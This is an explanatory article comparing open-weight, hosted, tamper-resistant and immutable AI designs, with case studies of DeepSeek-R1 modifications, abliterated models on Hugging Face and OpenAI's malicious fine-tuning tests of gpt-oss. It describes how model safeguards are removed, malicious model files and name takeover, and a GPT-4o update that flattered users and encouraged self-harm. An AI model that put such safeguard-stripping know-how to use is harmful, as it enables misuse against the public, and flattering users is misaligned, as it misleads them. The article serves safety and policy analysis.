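# AI systems that outsiders can modify, compared with locked-down designs

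## What it means to modify an AI system or to lock it

AI systems differ in who can change them once they are in use. Some developers let anyone download and modify their models, as Meta has done with Llama and Alibaba with Qwen. Others keep the model on their own servers and let the public use it only over the internet, as Anthropic does with Claude. A few designers want systems that nobody can modify, including themselves. The choice affects what researchers can inspect, whether businesses can adapt the system, how easily criminals can misuse it, and who can repair it.

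In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, approved a non-binding *Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language*. In it, they acknowledged that the meaning of open-weight and open source AI "remains contested" and asked developers to stop calling a system "open" without naming the parts they release.

### Weights, training and safeguards

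Suppose a bakery wants a chat assistant on its website to answer questions about opening hours, cake orders and allergens. It starts with an existing language model, a program that computes a likely next piece of text from the text so far. The output depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers that the program combines with the customer's question.

Training sets a model's numerical weights. The developer runs the model over a very large body of text, measures how far its predictions are from the words that follow, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Nobody writes the weights by hand or can read them the way a programmer reads code.

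The finished model contains nothing about this bakery. The owner can supply the price list as written instructions that accompany every customer's question, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Or she can fine-tune the model by training it further on, say, a few thousand of the shop's old e-mails. This changes the weights, and the model's replies then resemble the shop's own. This later stage of training matters more than it used to. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that gains in AI capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

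A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Suppose the developer has trained the model never to promise that a food is safe for someone with an allergy. That safeguard sits in the weights. The bakery might add a safeguard outside the weights, such as a filter that blocks any reply containing the words "nut-free" unless the recipe database lists the product as nut-free. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who holds the model can trivially switch off an external filter. Trained-in safeguards take more effort to remove, but further training can weaken them, even unintentionally. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless examples was enough to bring out harmful behaviour. So the bakery could train the model only on its own harmless e-mails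 and still end up with an assistant that promises customers with allergies that a cake is safe.

### What can change, and who can change it

A person could modify more than one thing in the bakery example. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) separates the model (its datasets, code and weights) from the system that people use. The system also includes standing instructions, an interface, usage logs, content filters and hardware. Changing the nut filter changes the system but not the model.

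A running instance is one copy of the model, loaded into a computer's memory and at work, together with the conversation so far and any notes the software has saved. Whoever controls that computer can stop the instance, restart it, edit its notes or interfere with its internal activity as it computes. These changes usually last only as long as the instance or its saved notes do, whereas a change to the weights carries over to every copy made afterwards.

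Such changes might come from the developer that trained the model, or from the legitimate user, here the bakery, which runs the model or pays for access to it. They might also come from an attacker who wants to change the model for a harmful end. Some attackers break into somebody else's machine, but if the model is published, an attacker can download a copy and alter that.

The last party that may modify an AI system is the system itself. The G7 ministers define an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which covers a wide range of changes. An assistant that saves notes about returning customers changes its own later behaviour in a small way. An agent, a system that carries out tasks by operating other software, could also edit its own instructions or program files if its operator lets it write to them. To change its own weights, it would need write access to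 them and enough computing power for training, neither of which an ordinary chat provides.

### Closed, tamper-resistant and immutable

People often call a system "locked" without saying who is locked out. GPT-4o, for example, is a hosted model, meaning it stays on its provider's servers and outsiders never hold the weights. OpenAI updated it in April 2025, then restored the previous version after external evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The model's behaviour changed twice within weeks while it remained closed, and its users could neither make nor prevent those changes.

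Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published. It has more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. If evaluators found the same fault in it, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and take down the old one, but it would have no control over the copies people already have, which their holders can modify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise says that open-weight models in general "resist single-developer control".

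"Closed" describes who holds the weights. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives when someone changes the model's weights or internal activity while keeping the model useful. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make the work onerous. According to the Singapore document, the best current methods for keeping a removed capability from returning withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one round of small adjustments to the weights. That is little protection against a determined person with the right hardware.

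Nobody, including the developer, can change an immutable system once it is running. GPT-4o was never immutable, and neither is a downloaded copy of gpt-oss-120b. To get closer to immutability, an engineer can run a program inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that hides its contents from the machine's owner and can prove which program it is running. Even then, "immutable" applies only to the program and the weights, because the conversation in memory has to change for the system to respond.

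An immutable AI system cannot be repaired, so any faults remain. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) list repair, along with shutdown and dismantling, as a means of control, which they define as the human ability to retain or regain control of a situation when the normal ways of instructing a system fail. Shutting down an immutable system may still be possible, since somebody may own the power supply. But Critch and Krueger note that some machines, such as the internet, have no owner and are hard to shut down by legitimate means. A sealed program with copies on many people's computers would be hard to shut down for much the same reason.

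### The four freedoms, and why weights alone fall short

The best-known standard for openness comes from the Open Source Initiative, a body founded in 1998 to maintain the definition of open source software and approve licences for it. In October 2024 it released version 1.0 of an Open Source AI Definition. An AI system qualifies if its terms give everyone the freedom to:

- use it for any purpose, without asking permission;
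- study how it works and inspect its components;
- modify it for any purpose, including to change its output;
- share it with others, modified or not, for any purpose.

The freedom to modify a system is of little use without the right materials, so the definition also requires the "preferred form for making modifications". This includes the weights and other parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

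An open-weight release may supply nothing but the weights. Anyone who has them can run, copy and fine-tune the model, but often cannot find out why it behaves as it does. If the bakery's assistant keeps confusing sesame with poppy seed, the cause may lie in the training text, which only the developer has seen. The Open Source Initiative argues in its essay on open weights that such releases limit outsiders to "superficial fine-tuning". "Superficial" is too dismissive, since fine-tuning can strip a model of its safeguards. But the Initiative is right that having only the weights limits how well outsiders can study a model, and it also limits some kinds of modification. Basdevant and colleagues observe that if training data turns out to be fraudulent, or its owner withdraws consent, there seems to be no trivial way to remove it from the model short of retraining the whole system. Retraining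 requires the data and the code, which an open-weight release may not include.

Licences are the other obstacle. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* (2026) reports that Meta's terms for Llama restrict commercial use above certain numbers of users and forbid using the model to train competitors, so users are not free to use the model for whatever purpose they choose. Volunteers tried out the definition on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because of missing components or incompatible legal terms. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says that these results are not certifications.

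Some critics think the definition is too lenient. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls it "terrible" because it allows a developer to keep training data secret. He argues that the training data is a neural network's source code, since it is how the model gets programmed. The Initiative replies that practitioners do not necessarily use the original data when they modify a trained model, and that requiring all of it would exclude open source from fields such as medicine, where the law forbids sharing patients' records. Who is right depends on the modification, since the weights and some code are enough to adapt a finished model, but removing what it learned from a particular source requires the training data.

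The G7 ministers avoided a single pass mark and described four grades:

- "Weights Available" covers free weights under a licence that restricts their use.
- "Open Weights" requires an open source licence.
- "Open Source AI" adds the training code and the training data, with a description in place of any data that the developer cannot legally or technically share.
- "Open Source AI with Open Data" allows no such exception.

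TechTarget notes that many people use "open-weight" more loosely, for any model they can download, whatever its licence. This looser sense is the useful one for determining who is physically able to alter a model, because a licence does not stop someone who has the file from changing it.

### Two routes to outside modification

An outsider is anyone other than the developer. The more familiar way to let outsiders modify a system is open release, in which the developer publishes the weights, with or without the system's other components, and anyone can download a copy. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) note in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* that a person who downloads a model gains autonomy and privacy that access through a provider does not guarantee. Outsiders have made many derivatives of released models such as DeepSeek-R1.

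The other route is human-AI integration, in which a system works continuously as part of a person's body or decisions and that person can adjust it. Critch and Krueger mention a direct neurological link as one possible channel for instructing an AI system. Some people with diabetes already modify the software on wearable devices that dose their insulin automatically. The argument for letting them make changes is that the system acts on their own bodies. A bad modification first harms the person who made it, whereas someone who alters a downloaded language model may well put strangers at risk.

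### Feasibility, security and safety

One of the three measures for comparing these designs is feasibility, which covers whether an outsider can make a change at all and, for a locked design, whether the lock can hold. *When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025) points out that most people cannot modify a model, even if its licence allows it, when fine-tuning requires very expensive computing power. The cost varies greatly with the method. According to the newsletter AI Central, techniques that train only a small part of a model can adapt it to a specialised task within hours on a single high-end graphics processor. Almost no one can afford to retrain a large model from scratch.

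Security is about who can alter the system without authority. For a hosted model, that could be someone who breaks into the provider's servers or misuses an employee's access. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can change it without needing authority, so the danger is that other people may have changed the copy before the user received it. Casper and colleagues warn that open-weight models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution, and that any contributor could plant a hidden harmful behaviour. A bakery that downloads somebody else's "improved" version has to trust that person.

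Safety covers both the harm caused by changes and the harm caused by faults nobody can correct. If only the first counted, the most rigid design would always seem safest. The harm depends on how capable the model is, and Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by only 6 to 12 months. It also depends on what people could already do by other means. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) stresses that widely available proprietary models also enable misuse at scale, so a fair assessment looks at the extra risk that openness adds.

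The table shows what each party is able to change, whether or not a licence or a law permits it.

| Design | Developer | Legitimate user | Attacker | System itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Weights, software and instance, at any time | Own instructions and settings; weights only through a fine-tuning service, if the provider sells one | Weights only by breaking in or misusing such a service | What the provider's software permits, such as saved notes |
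| Open-weight model | Future versions, but no copy already taken | Everything in their own copy | Everything in their own copy | What the holder's software permits |
| Open-weight model with tamper-resistant safeguards | Future versions, but no copy already taken | Everything, though some changes cost more | Everything, though removing safeguards costs more | What the holder's software permits |
| Immutable system | Nothing once it runs | Nothing beyond what they type in | Nothing, as long as the seal holds | Its working memory only |
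| Human-AI integration | Whatever its updates reach | Settings, and the software where the wearer has access to it | Whatever the device leaves exposed | Its own adjustments, within set limits |

Real products often fit more than one of these rows. A bakery that rents access to Llama from a hosting company is using an open-weight model, but the company hosts the copy that answers the bakery's customers. The bakery can modify the weights only if the company allows it or if it downloads its own copy.

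## DeepSeek-R1 and what outsiders made of released models

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published the weights of its model R1 in January 2025 under the permissive MIT licence, which lets anyone alter the model, rename it and sell the result. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It performed nearly as well as the best American models of the time at a much lower cost. DeepSeek kept the training data private, so R1 is "Open Weights" rather than "Open Source AI" on the G7's scale.

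Users outside China soon ran into R1's political censorship. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected about 10,030 English questions that R1 censored but three American models treated as harmless. R1 refused outright in only 2.7% of cases. In the rest it skipped its reasoning and produced a stock statement in China's favour. Some Chinese chatbots already censored answers on their own websites, but Naseh and colleagues believe that R1 was the first model to carry such censorship in its weights. The censorship therefore persisted when R1 ran on a private computer with no connection to DeepSeek.

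### Perplexity's R1 1776

Perplexity, the Californian AI search company, released a retrained version of R1 in mid-February 2025 and named it R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company first identified about 300 topics censored in China. It built software to detect those topics in several languages and used it to gather 40,000 user prompts that had set off censored responses. It then trained R1 further on such prompts, paired with factual answers. Perplexity said that finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was among the hardest parts, and it has not disclosed where they came from.

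Perplexity tested R1 1776, its modified version of DeepSeek-R1, on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and AI models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or sanitise its answer. On the download page, *R1 1776*, Perplexity promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information" and reports that the model matched DeepSeek-R1's scores on mathematics and reasoning. But Perplexity wrote the test, picked the judges and sold access to the model, so the checks by outsiders are stronger evidence.

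Alex Colville tried the free version for China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek*, published in early March 2025. R1 1776 handled most contentious topics with more nuance than the original when he used English, but its answers in Chinese had hardly changed. In Chinese, it still described Taiwan as part of China "since ancient times" and praised the government's record in Xinjiang, where human rights abuses are well documented.

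Naseh and colleagues sent their whole set of questions to R1 1776 and found no censored replies. Their questions were in English, though, so this doesn't contradict what Colville saw in Chinese. To check accuracy, they had two OpenAI models compare R1 1776's answers to 600 questions with answers they had obtained from the original R1 by getting past its censorship. One judge rated the original more factual in 58% of cases, the other in 62.5%. One of R1 1776's answers wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 protests and as a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy. AI judges make mistakes too, and these margins are moderate, but they suggest that Perplexity lost some accuracy in making the model more open.

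Compression unexpectedly changed which topics one model refused. Storing each of a model's weights in 8 bits instead of 16 saves memory but rounds the numbers slightly. Engineers call this quantization and expect it to leave the model's behaviour mostly unchanged. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) compared the 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a smaller R1 1776, with 70 billion parameters. The 8-bit version refused ten clusters of topics, none of which the 16-bit version refused. One of Perplexity's engineers confirmed to the researchers that the company had evaluated the 16-bit version during development but was serving customers the 8-bit one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

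Colville ran his tests before that date, so compression may account for part of what he saw. It can't easily explain why the English answers were better, because Rager and colleagues observed its effect in both languages. The retraining had left enough of the old behaviour in the weights for a little rounding to bring it back. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly argues that R1's censorship is more than a surface layer over a neutral model, but that people can still change it.

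### Other people's versions of R1

Several companies besides Perplexity built on R1, and their choices differed widely. Bespoke Labs, also in California, trained a smaller model on R1's output. Colville found that this model began its answer on Taiwan by calling for an open mind, then declared the island an integral part of China. Nvidia, which designs most of the processors used for AI, offered R1 to businesses through its own software, and China Media Project found no evidence of retraining in the trial version. Nvidia's product information described trustworthy AI as a "shared responsibility" and so left any retraining to its customers.

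Microsoft modified R1 partly to add restrictions. According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, the company trained R1 on about 350,000 multilingual examples covering topics with reported biases, plus 110,000 examples of safe behaviour. The safety examples came from Tulu 3, a public training set from the Allen Institute for AI. Microsoft then collected 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on topics that R1 blocked, and measured how often the new model answered and how satisfactory the answers were. It says that its version answers most of what R1 blocked and does better than R1 1776 on safety benchmarks, though these are again a company's claims about its own product.

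Microsoft had a good reason to combine the two aims, because political censorship and safeguards overlap. Naseh and colleagues examined an older public collection of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive in China. OpenAI, an American company, has no reason to protect the Chinese government, yet its o3-mini-high model refused about 83% of them. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful and merely had a Chinese setting. Training a model to answer every prompt in the collection would therefore remove safeguards along with the censorship.

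### Research that depended on the release

Casper and colleagues say the release of R1 enabled independent safety research on a model near the frontier, and cite work by Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. In another example, Rager and colleagues set out to list every topic a model refuses to discuss, including topics no tester would think to try. Their program gets the model to name sensitive subjects, checks which ones it actually refuses to discuss, and uses each of those to start the next round.

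They first tried the method on a model whose safety training data is public, so they could check the results against a known list of 36 topics. The program found 83% of them, a small gain over the 77% found by simply asking the model for its forbidden topics. With R1, simply asking revealed none of the topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, while the program found a long list, from Taiwan to the COVID-19 pandemic.

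The researchers could run the same program on one of Anthropic's hosted models because Anthropic's interface accepted the input the program needs, while OpenAI's and Google's didn't. Outsiders who study hosted models depend on such decisions, which a provider can reverse. With downloaded weights, researchers can run any test they have the hardware for and repeat it years later on the identical model. They can also tell which behaviour comes from the weights and which from a filter around them. Naseh and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of their questions when they ran it themselves, but censored far more on its official website.

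Rager and colleagues could not tell from R1's weights whether DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to refuse a given topic or whether the refusal had spread by accident from related topics. They would have needed the training data to find out.

### Thousands of stripped models

Anyone who can retrain a model to discuss Tiananmen can also retrain one to discuss explosives, and many people have. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, published in the newsletter Transformer in November, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models in July with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". An abliterated model is one altered so that it no longer refuses requests.

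Two other counts are similar in size. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) put the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face at over 6,000 in May 2026, against about 600 in 2024. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports more than 8,000 results for a search on the word. The three figures measure slightly different things, so they can't be combined into a trend, but the tenfold rise since 2024 is too large to be explained by differences in counting. None of them measures use. One popular model may appear dozens of times in different sizes and compressions, and many uploads may have hardly any users, but the counts also omit every abliterated model that its maker labelled differently or kept private.

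Much of the growth is due to automation. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told WXXI News that stripping a model used to take a senior specialist at a leading laboratory, but now a person with a $400 laptop can do it. It can take just a few minutes.

The danger of a stripped model depends on what the original could do. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic's September 2026 tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model that produced working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request. Anthropic sells a competing closed model and has an interest in this result, but the uploaders make similar claims. One says that its stripped GLM-5.3 refuses just 7.5% of harmful requests.

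Such models have legitimate uses. Security teams need to imitate attackers, which ordinary models often refuse to help with, and some users surely just want a model that doesn't lecture them. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops one of the stripping tools, told Stokel-Walker that the process only "turns a model into an answering machine". That is a fair description of the software, but the resulting model will also answer the few people the safeguards were meant to stop, and nobody is monitoring what they ask.

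Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Adults are also victims. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that after the site Civitai banned image models that recreate the likeness of real people, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes a later study by the non-profit AI Forensics, which found tools on Hugging Face that can generate sexual deepfakes. The site's users can compare these tools and help one another improve them.

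Downloading a model can also harm the person who downloads it. A model file may contain program code as well as weights, and an attacker can hide malicious code in it. The software firm JFrog scanned Hugging Face in 2024 and flagged about 100 suspicious models, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that some cloud services and thousands of open-source projects fetch a model by its name. If the original owner has deleted or transferred the model, an attacker may be able to take over the name and have those services fetch a malicious file instead. Microsoft's and Google's AI platforms were vulnerable to this. Both kinds of attack can work regardless of a model's safeguards.

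### Who has the hardware

The $400 laptop cannot hold R1 in memory. R1 has 671 billion parameters, and Perplexity published R1 1776 in a format that uses two bytes for each, so the model needs about 1,342 gigabytes of memory. A cheap laptop has perhaps 8 or 16. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need 5,600 gigabytes in the same format.

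Compressing a model to 4 bits per parameter, or half a byte, cuts the memory requirement to a quarter. Training requires more memory because the computer must also store the correction it is about to make to each weight and a running record of earlier corrections. A common rule of thumb for full retraining is 16 bytes per parameter. The table applies these figures to four model sizes. DeepSeek published reduced versions of R1 in the two smallest sizes.

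| Model | Parameters | Memory to hold it at 4 bits | Memory to hold it at 16 bits | Memory to retrain it in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small version of R1 | 8 billion | 4 GB | 16 GB | 128 GB |
| Medium version of R1 | 70 billion | 35 GB | 140 GB | 1,120 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 336 GB | 1,342 GB | 10,736 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 5,600 GB | 44,800 GB |

A typical data-centre processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding R1 at 16 bits takes 17 processors and holding Kimi K3 takes 70. Full retraining would need at least 135 processors for R1 and 560 for Kimi K3, not counting the memory used to process the training text. Methods that train only a small added part avoid most of the extra memory but still require holding the whole model, so the "hold" columns show roughly the minimum needed.

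Few people own 135 such processors, but they can be rented. At $3 an hour each, a day of retraining R1 would cost just under $10,000. Failed runs, preparing training examples and paying engineers who can keep so many processors working together would add a good deal more. Naseh and colleagues consider retraining R1 beyond academic resources. That may be too pessimistic for a rich laboratory with a narrow aim, but it is right for most university groups and nearly all individuals. Paris and Rismani add that chip prices and export controls affect who can get the computing power, and the developer who permits modification has no say over either.

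So in practice, only companies, governments, well-funded laboratories and criminals with money can modify a very large model. Almost anyone can modify a small one, and there Schwartz's laptop is a fair description. This division matters less than it seems, because once one person has stripped a large model and uploaded it, others need only the hardware to run it, and they may not even need that. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a start-up that sells access to a stripped GLM-5.3 through a web browser. The service includes a moderation layer that customers can set up themselves, but it has no robust identity checks.

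### What anyone can still control

DeepSeek can't recall R1, and nobody can delete every copy. Other companies still influence how easily people find and run the altered versions.

Hugging Face has the most direct influence over distribution. Its content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that similar models stayed up, including others by the same uploader, and the company did not answer his questions about the difference in treatment. The policy is hard to apply partly because it depends on what a model was designed to do, and a model that never refuses may have no particular purpose.

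Takedowns also tend to move files elsewhere. The image models of real people reached Hugging Face because Civitai had expelled them, and they were still available more than a week after the press reported this, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Civitai had acted under pressure from payment processors, which can force a commercial site to act but have little power over people who swap files for free. Removal from a large site still has some value, because a casual offender who can't find the file in a search may well give up. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but that there is a gap between this and handing out stripped models on a mass scale.

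Cloud companies control the computing power that large models require. They could ask who is renting hundreds of processors, or refuse to host models whose safeguards have been removed. This would hamper a person who wants to modify Kimi K3, but not someone modifying an 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop. These measures will become less effective as developers make small models more capable.

People who modify a model can take on legal duties themselves. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy on copyright. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, somebody who modifies such a model also becomes a provider if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Their duties cover only the modification. The guidelines are not binding,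 but they set out how the Commission interprets the law.

R1 shows how high this threshold is. DeepSeek built it on an earlier model, V3, which according to the company's technical report uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, or fragment of a word, and which DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A standard estimate of training effort multiplies the active parameters by the tokens and then by six:

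6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A third of that is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. This leaves out R1's own additional training, which would raise the threshold a little. Perplexity has not published its computing budget, but if each of its 40,000 prompts came to 2,000 tokens including the answer, and it trained on the set three times, it would have processed 240 million tokens, using about 5.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. The threshold for becoming a provider under this test is some 20,000 times higher. On the same assumptions, it is nearly 1,800 times higher than the total for Microsoft's 460,000 examples.

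The rule makes sense if the aim is to catch companies that turn a released model into a substantially more capable one, and it spares thousands of small modifiers the paperwork. It is useless as a check on models stripped of their safeguards, because removing safeguards takes so little computing power. Rules on particular uses are better suited to that. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026. These bans don't depend on how much training a modifier did, but they will be harder to enforce against anonymous uploaders than against companies.

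### Whether releases will continue

Developers have strong commercial reasons to keep publishing weights. According to CBS News, open-weight models tend to be cheaper than closed ones and easier to customise, and researchers say China's embrace of them is helping it close the gap with the United States. Moonshot says Kimi K3 still trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some frontier closed models on certain tasks. American companies also support open weights. More than 70 firms, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit them. Nvidia, which has since agreed to buy Hugging Face, sells the processors on which people run downloaded models, so it gains when more people use them, whoever makes them.

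The signatories argue that openness allows people to find and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disagreed in a blog post a few days later. According to CBS News, he thinks open weights could just as well make safeguards harder to build. Each side's opinion suits its business, but that isn't a reason to dismiss either. The history of R1 supports about half of the signatories' claim. Outsiders discovered that compression had brought back the censorship in R1 1776, and Perplexity fixed it, but only on its own servers. People who had downloaded the model and compressed it themselves would have had to learn of the problem and deal with it on their own.

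A government could forbid its own developers to publish weights, but its residents could still download models from abroad, and copies already in circulation would remain there. A general ban in any one country would therefore give up the benefits of domestic releases and remove only some of the risk. Conditions on the most capable models seem more likely. A government might require developers to test before release how dangerous a modified version could become. Casper and colleagues also discuss staged deployment, in which a developer offers limited access first and watches for unexpected uses before deciding whether to publish the weights, which it cannot undo.

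The pressure to hold models back will grow with their abilities. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, said in November 2026 that open-weight models are "getting almost as good as frontier models". Casper and colleagues note that the leading closed developers were already reporting in 2025 that their systems were approaching critical risk thresholds. If open models stay only months behind, some developers will soon have to decide whether to publish a model they would consider too dangerous without its safeguards. Small and medium-sized open models will probably keep appearing whatever they decide. The release of the largest ones will depend largely on whether developers can build safeguards that last once outsiders have the weights.

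## gpt-oss and testing a model's worst modifications before release

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as they could make them. OpenAI could not intervene once the weights were public, so it wanted to know beforehand what a capable attacker could turn the model into. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* and call the method malicious fine-tuning.

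Developers of other recent open models had reported how often their models refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this rate describes only the version the developer publishes. People had already stripped the refusals from many open models and uploaded the results, and the original model's refusal rate doesn't show how dangerous those versions are.

### The imagined attacker

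Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, has good training software, can collect specialised data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but can't build a model of this quality from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the original training at 2.1 million processor-hours. At $3 an hour this would cost $6.3 million, so the attacker might spend as much on modifying the model as the original training cost. Running the modified model is far cheaper, because OpenAI compressed gpt-oss-120b to fit on a single 80-gigabyte processor, which anyone can rent for a few dollars an hour.

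The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing harmful prompts. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its general abilities held up. They then trained one copy on biology tasks and another on cybersecurity tasks, to try to make each more skilled in its field. Both copies practised with a web browser, and the cybersecurity copy also had a command line. The researchers used OpenAI's training software for its own reasoning models, which few attackers could match.

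OpenAI also tracks a third danger, AI that speeds up AI research, but the researchers did not train a copy of gpt-oss to test for it. They judged the model to be far below the level of concern and thought a modest amount of extra training was unlikely to change that.

### The threshold and the scores

OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, calls for extra safeguards when a model's capability reaches "High". In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. Having novices attempt this would be irresponsible, so the researchers tested the model on skills that such a project would require, most of them harmless in themselves, and compared its scores with those of human experts.

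They compared it mainly with OpenAI's hosted model o3, because the company had already judged o3 to be below High. They also tested an updated DeepSeek-R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking to see what the release would add to the models that anyone could already download.

| Test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss against the experts | Altered gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Higher | Lower |
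| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge | 80% | Lower | 1 point higher |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Lower |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Lower |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Not measured | Unknown | 3 points lower |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Not measured | Unknown | Neither solved any |

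The extra training made a large difference in biology. On questions that required long written answers, the published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, while the altered copy did better than the experts. But the altered copy did worse than the experts at working out why an experiment had gone wrong. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies the risks of biotechnology, helped run four further tests. On average, the altered copies scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above the updated R1.

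The training hardly helped in cybersecurity. The altered copy did slightly better than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. It didn't try the web browser in 74% of attempts. Most of its failures came from misjudging time limits, mishandling its tools and giving up on promising approaches too early, and had little to do with hacking.

An attacker could also let the model keep trying until it succeeds. Wallace and colleagues fitted a formula to their results to estimate how many attempts that would take:

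chance of success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α reflects how closely repeated attempts resemble one another. If attempts were independent, α would be 1, and a model that succeeds one time in five would need seven attempts for a 75% chance of at least one success. A model that keeps failing in the same way has a lower α and needs many more. For the professional challenges, the researchers estimated 367 attempts. Someone searching public code for weaknesses on their own computer could run that many, but hundreds of failed attempts on a stranger's live system would probably attract attention.

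OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a little to the biological capabilities already available in open models, without advancing them significantly. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August 2025.

### Whether an attacker could do better

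The case for trusting the result is that OpenAI has better training software and more expertise than almost any attacker. If its researchers couldn't push the model to High, a criminal group with worse software and less expertise probably couldn't either. This is a good argument about attackers who try roughly what OpenAI tried.

"Worst-case" is too strong a name for what OpenAI measured, because an experiment of this kind can't rule out a modification worse than the ones the researchers found. OpenAI acknowledges this limit for its hacking scores, which it says are probably lower bounds because better software around the model could raise them substantially.

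Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several ways their work may have fallen short. Their training data was fairly small and left out whole skills. The hacking set, for example, had 264 competition challenges but no examples of real, previously unknown vulnerabilities, which an intelligence service may have in a private collection. The researchers also gave the model only simple tools, although other groups have found that software that divides a task among several copies of a model can improve results. They did not try to restore the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

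OpenAI also trained the model on successful solutions by a stronger model of its own and had it choose the best of several possible next steps. Neither method raised its hacking scores by more than four percentage points. Reassuringly, there was no sign in August 2025 that OpenAI had overlooked an easy gain in cybersecurity. The biology result is less reassuring because the altered model came close to the yardstick.

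The inference from "below o3" to "below High" is only as reliable as OpenAI's earlier judgement that o3 itself was below High. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method before the release and points out that o3 had already beaten the expert scores in three of four biology evaluations. The exception was the exam on errors in published procedures, so the judgement of o3 depended heavily on that one exam. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI describe that exam's 54% mark as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, while the company's model card describes it as the experts' consensus score.

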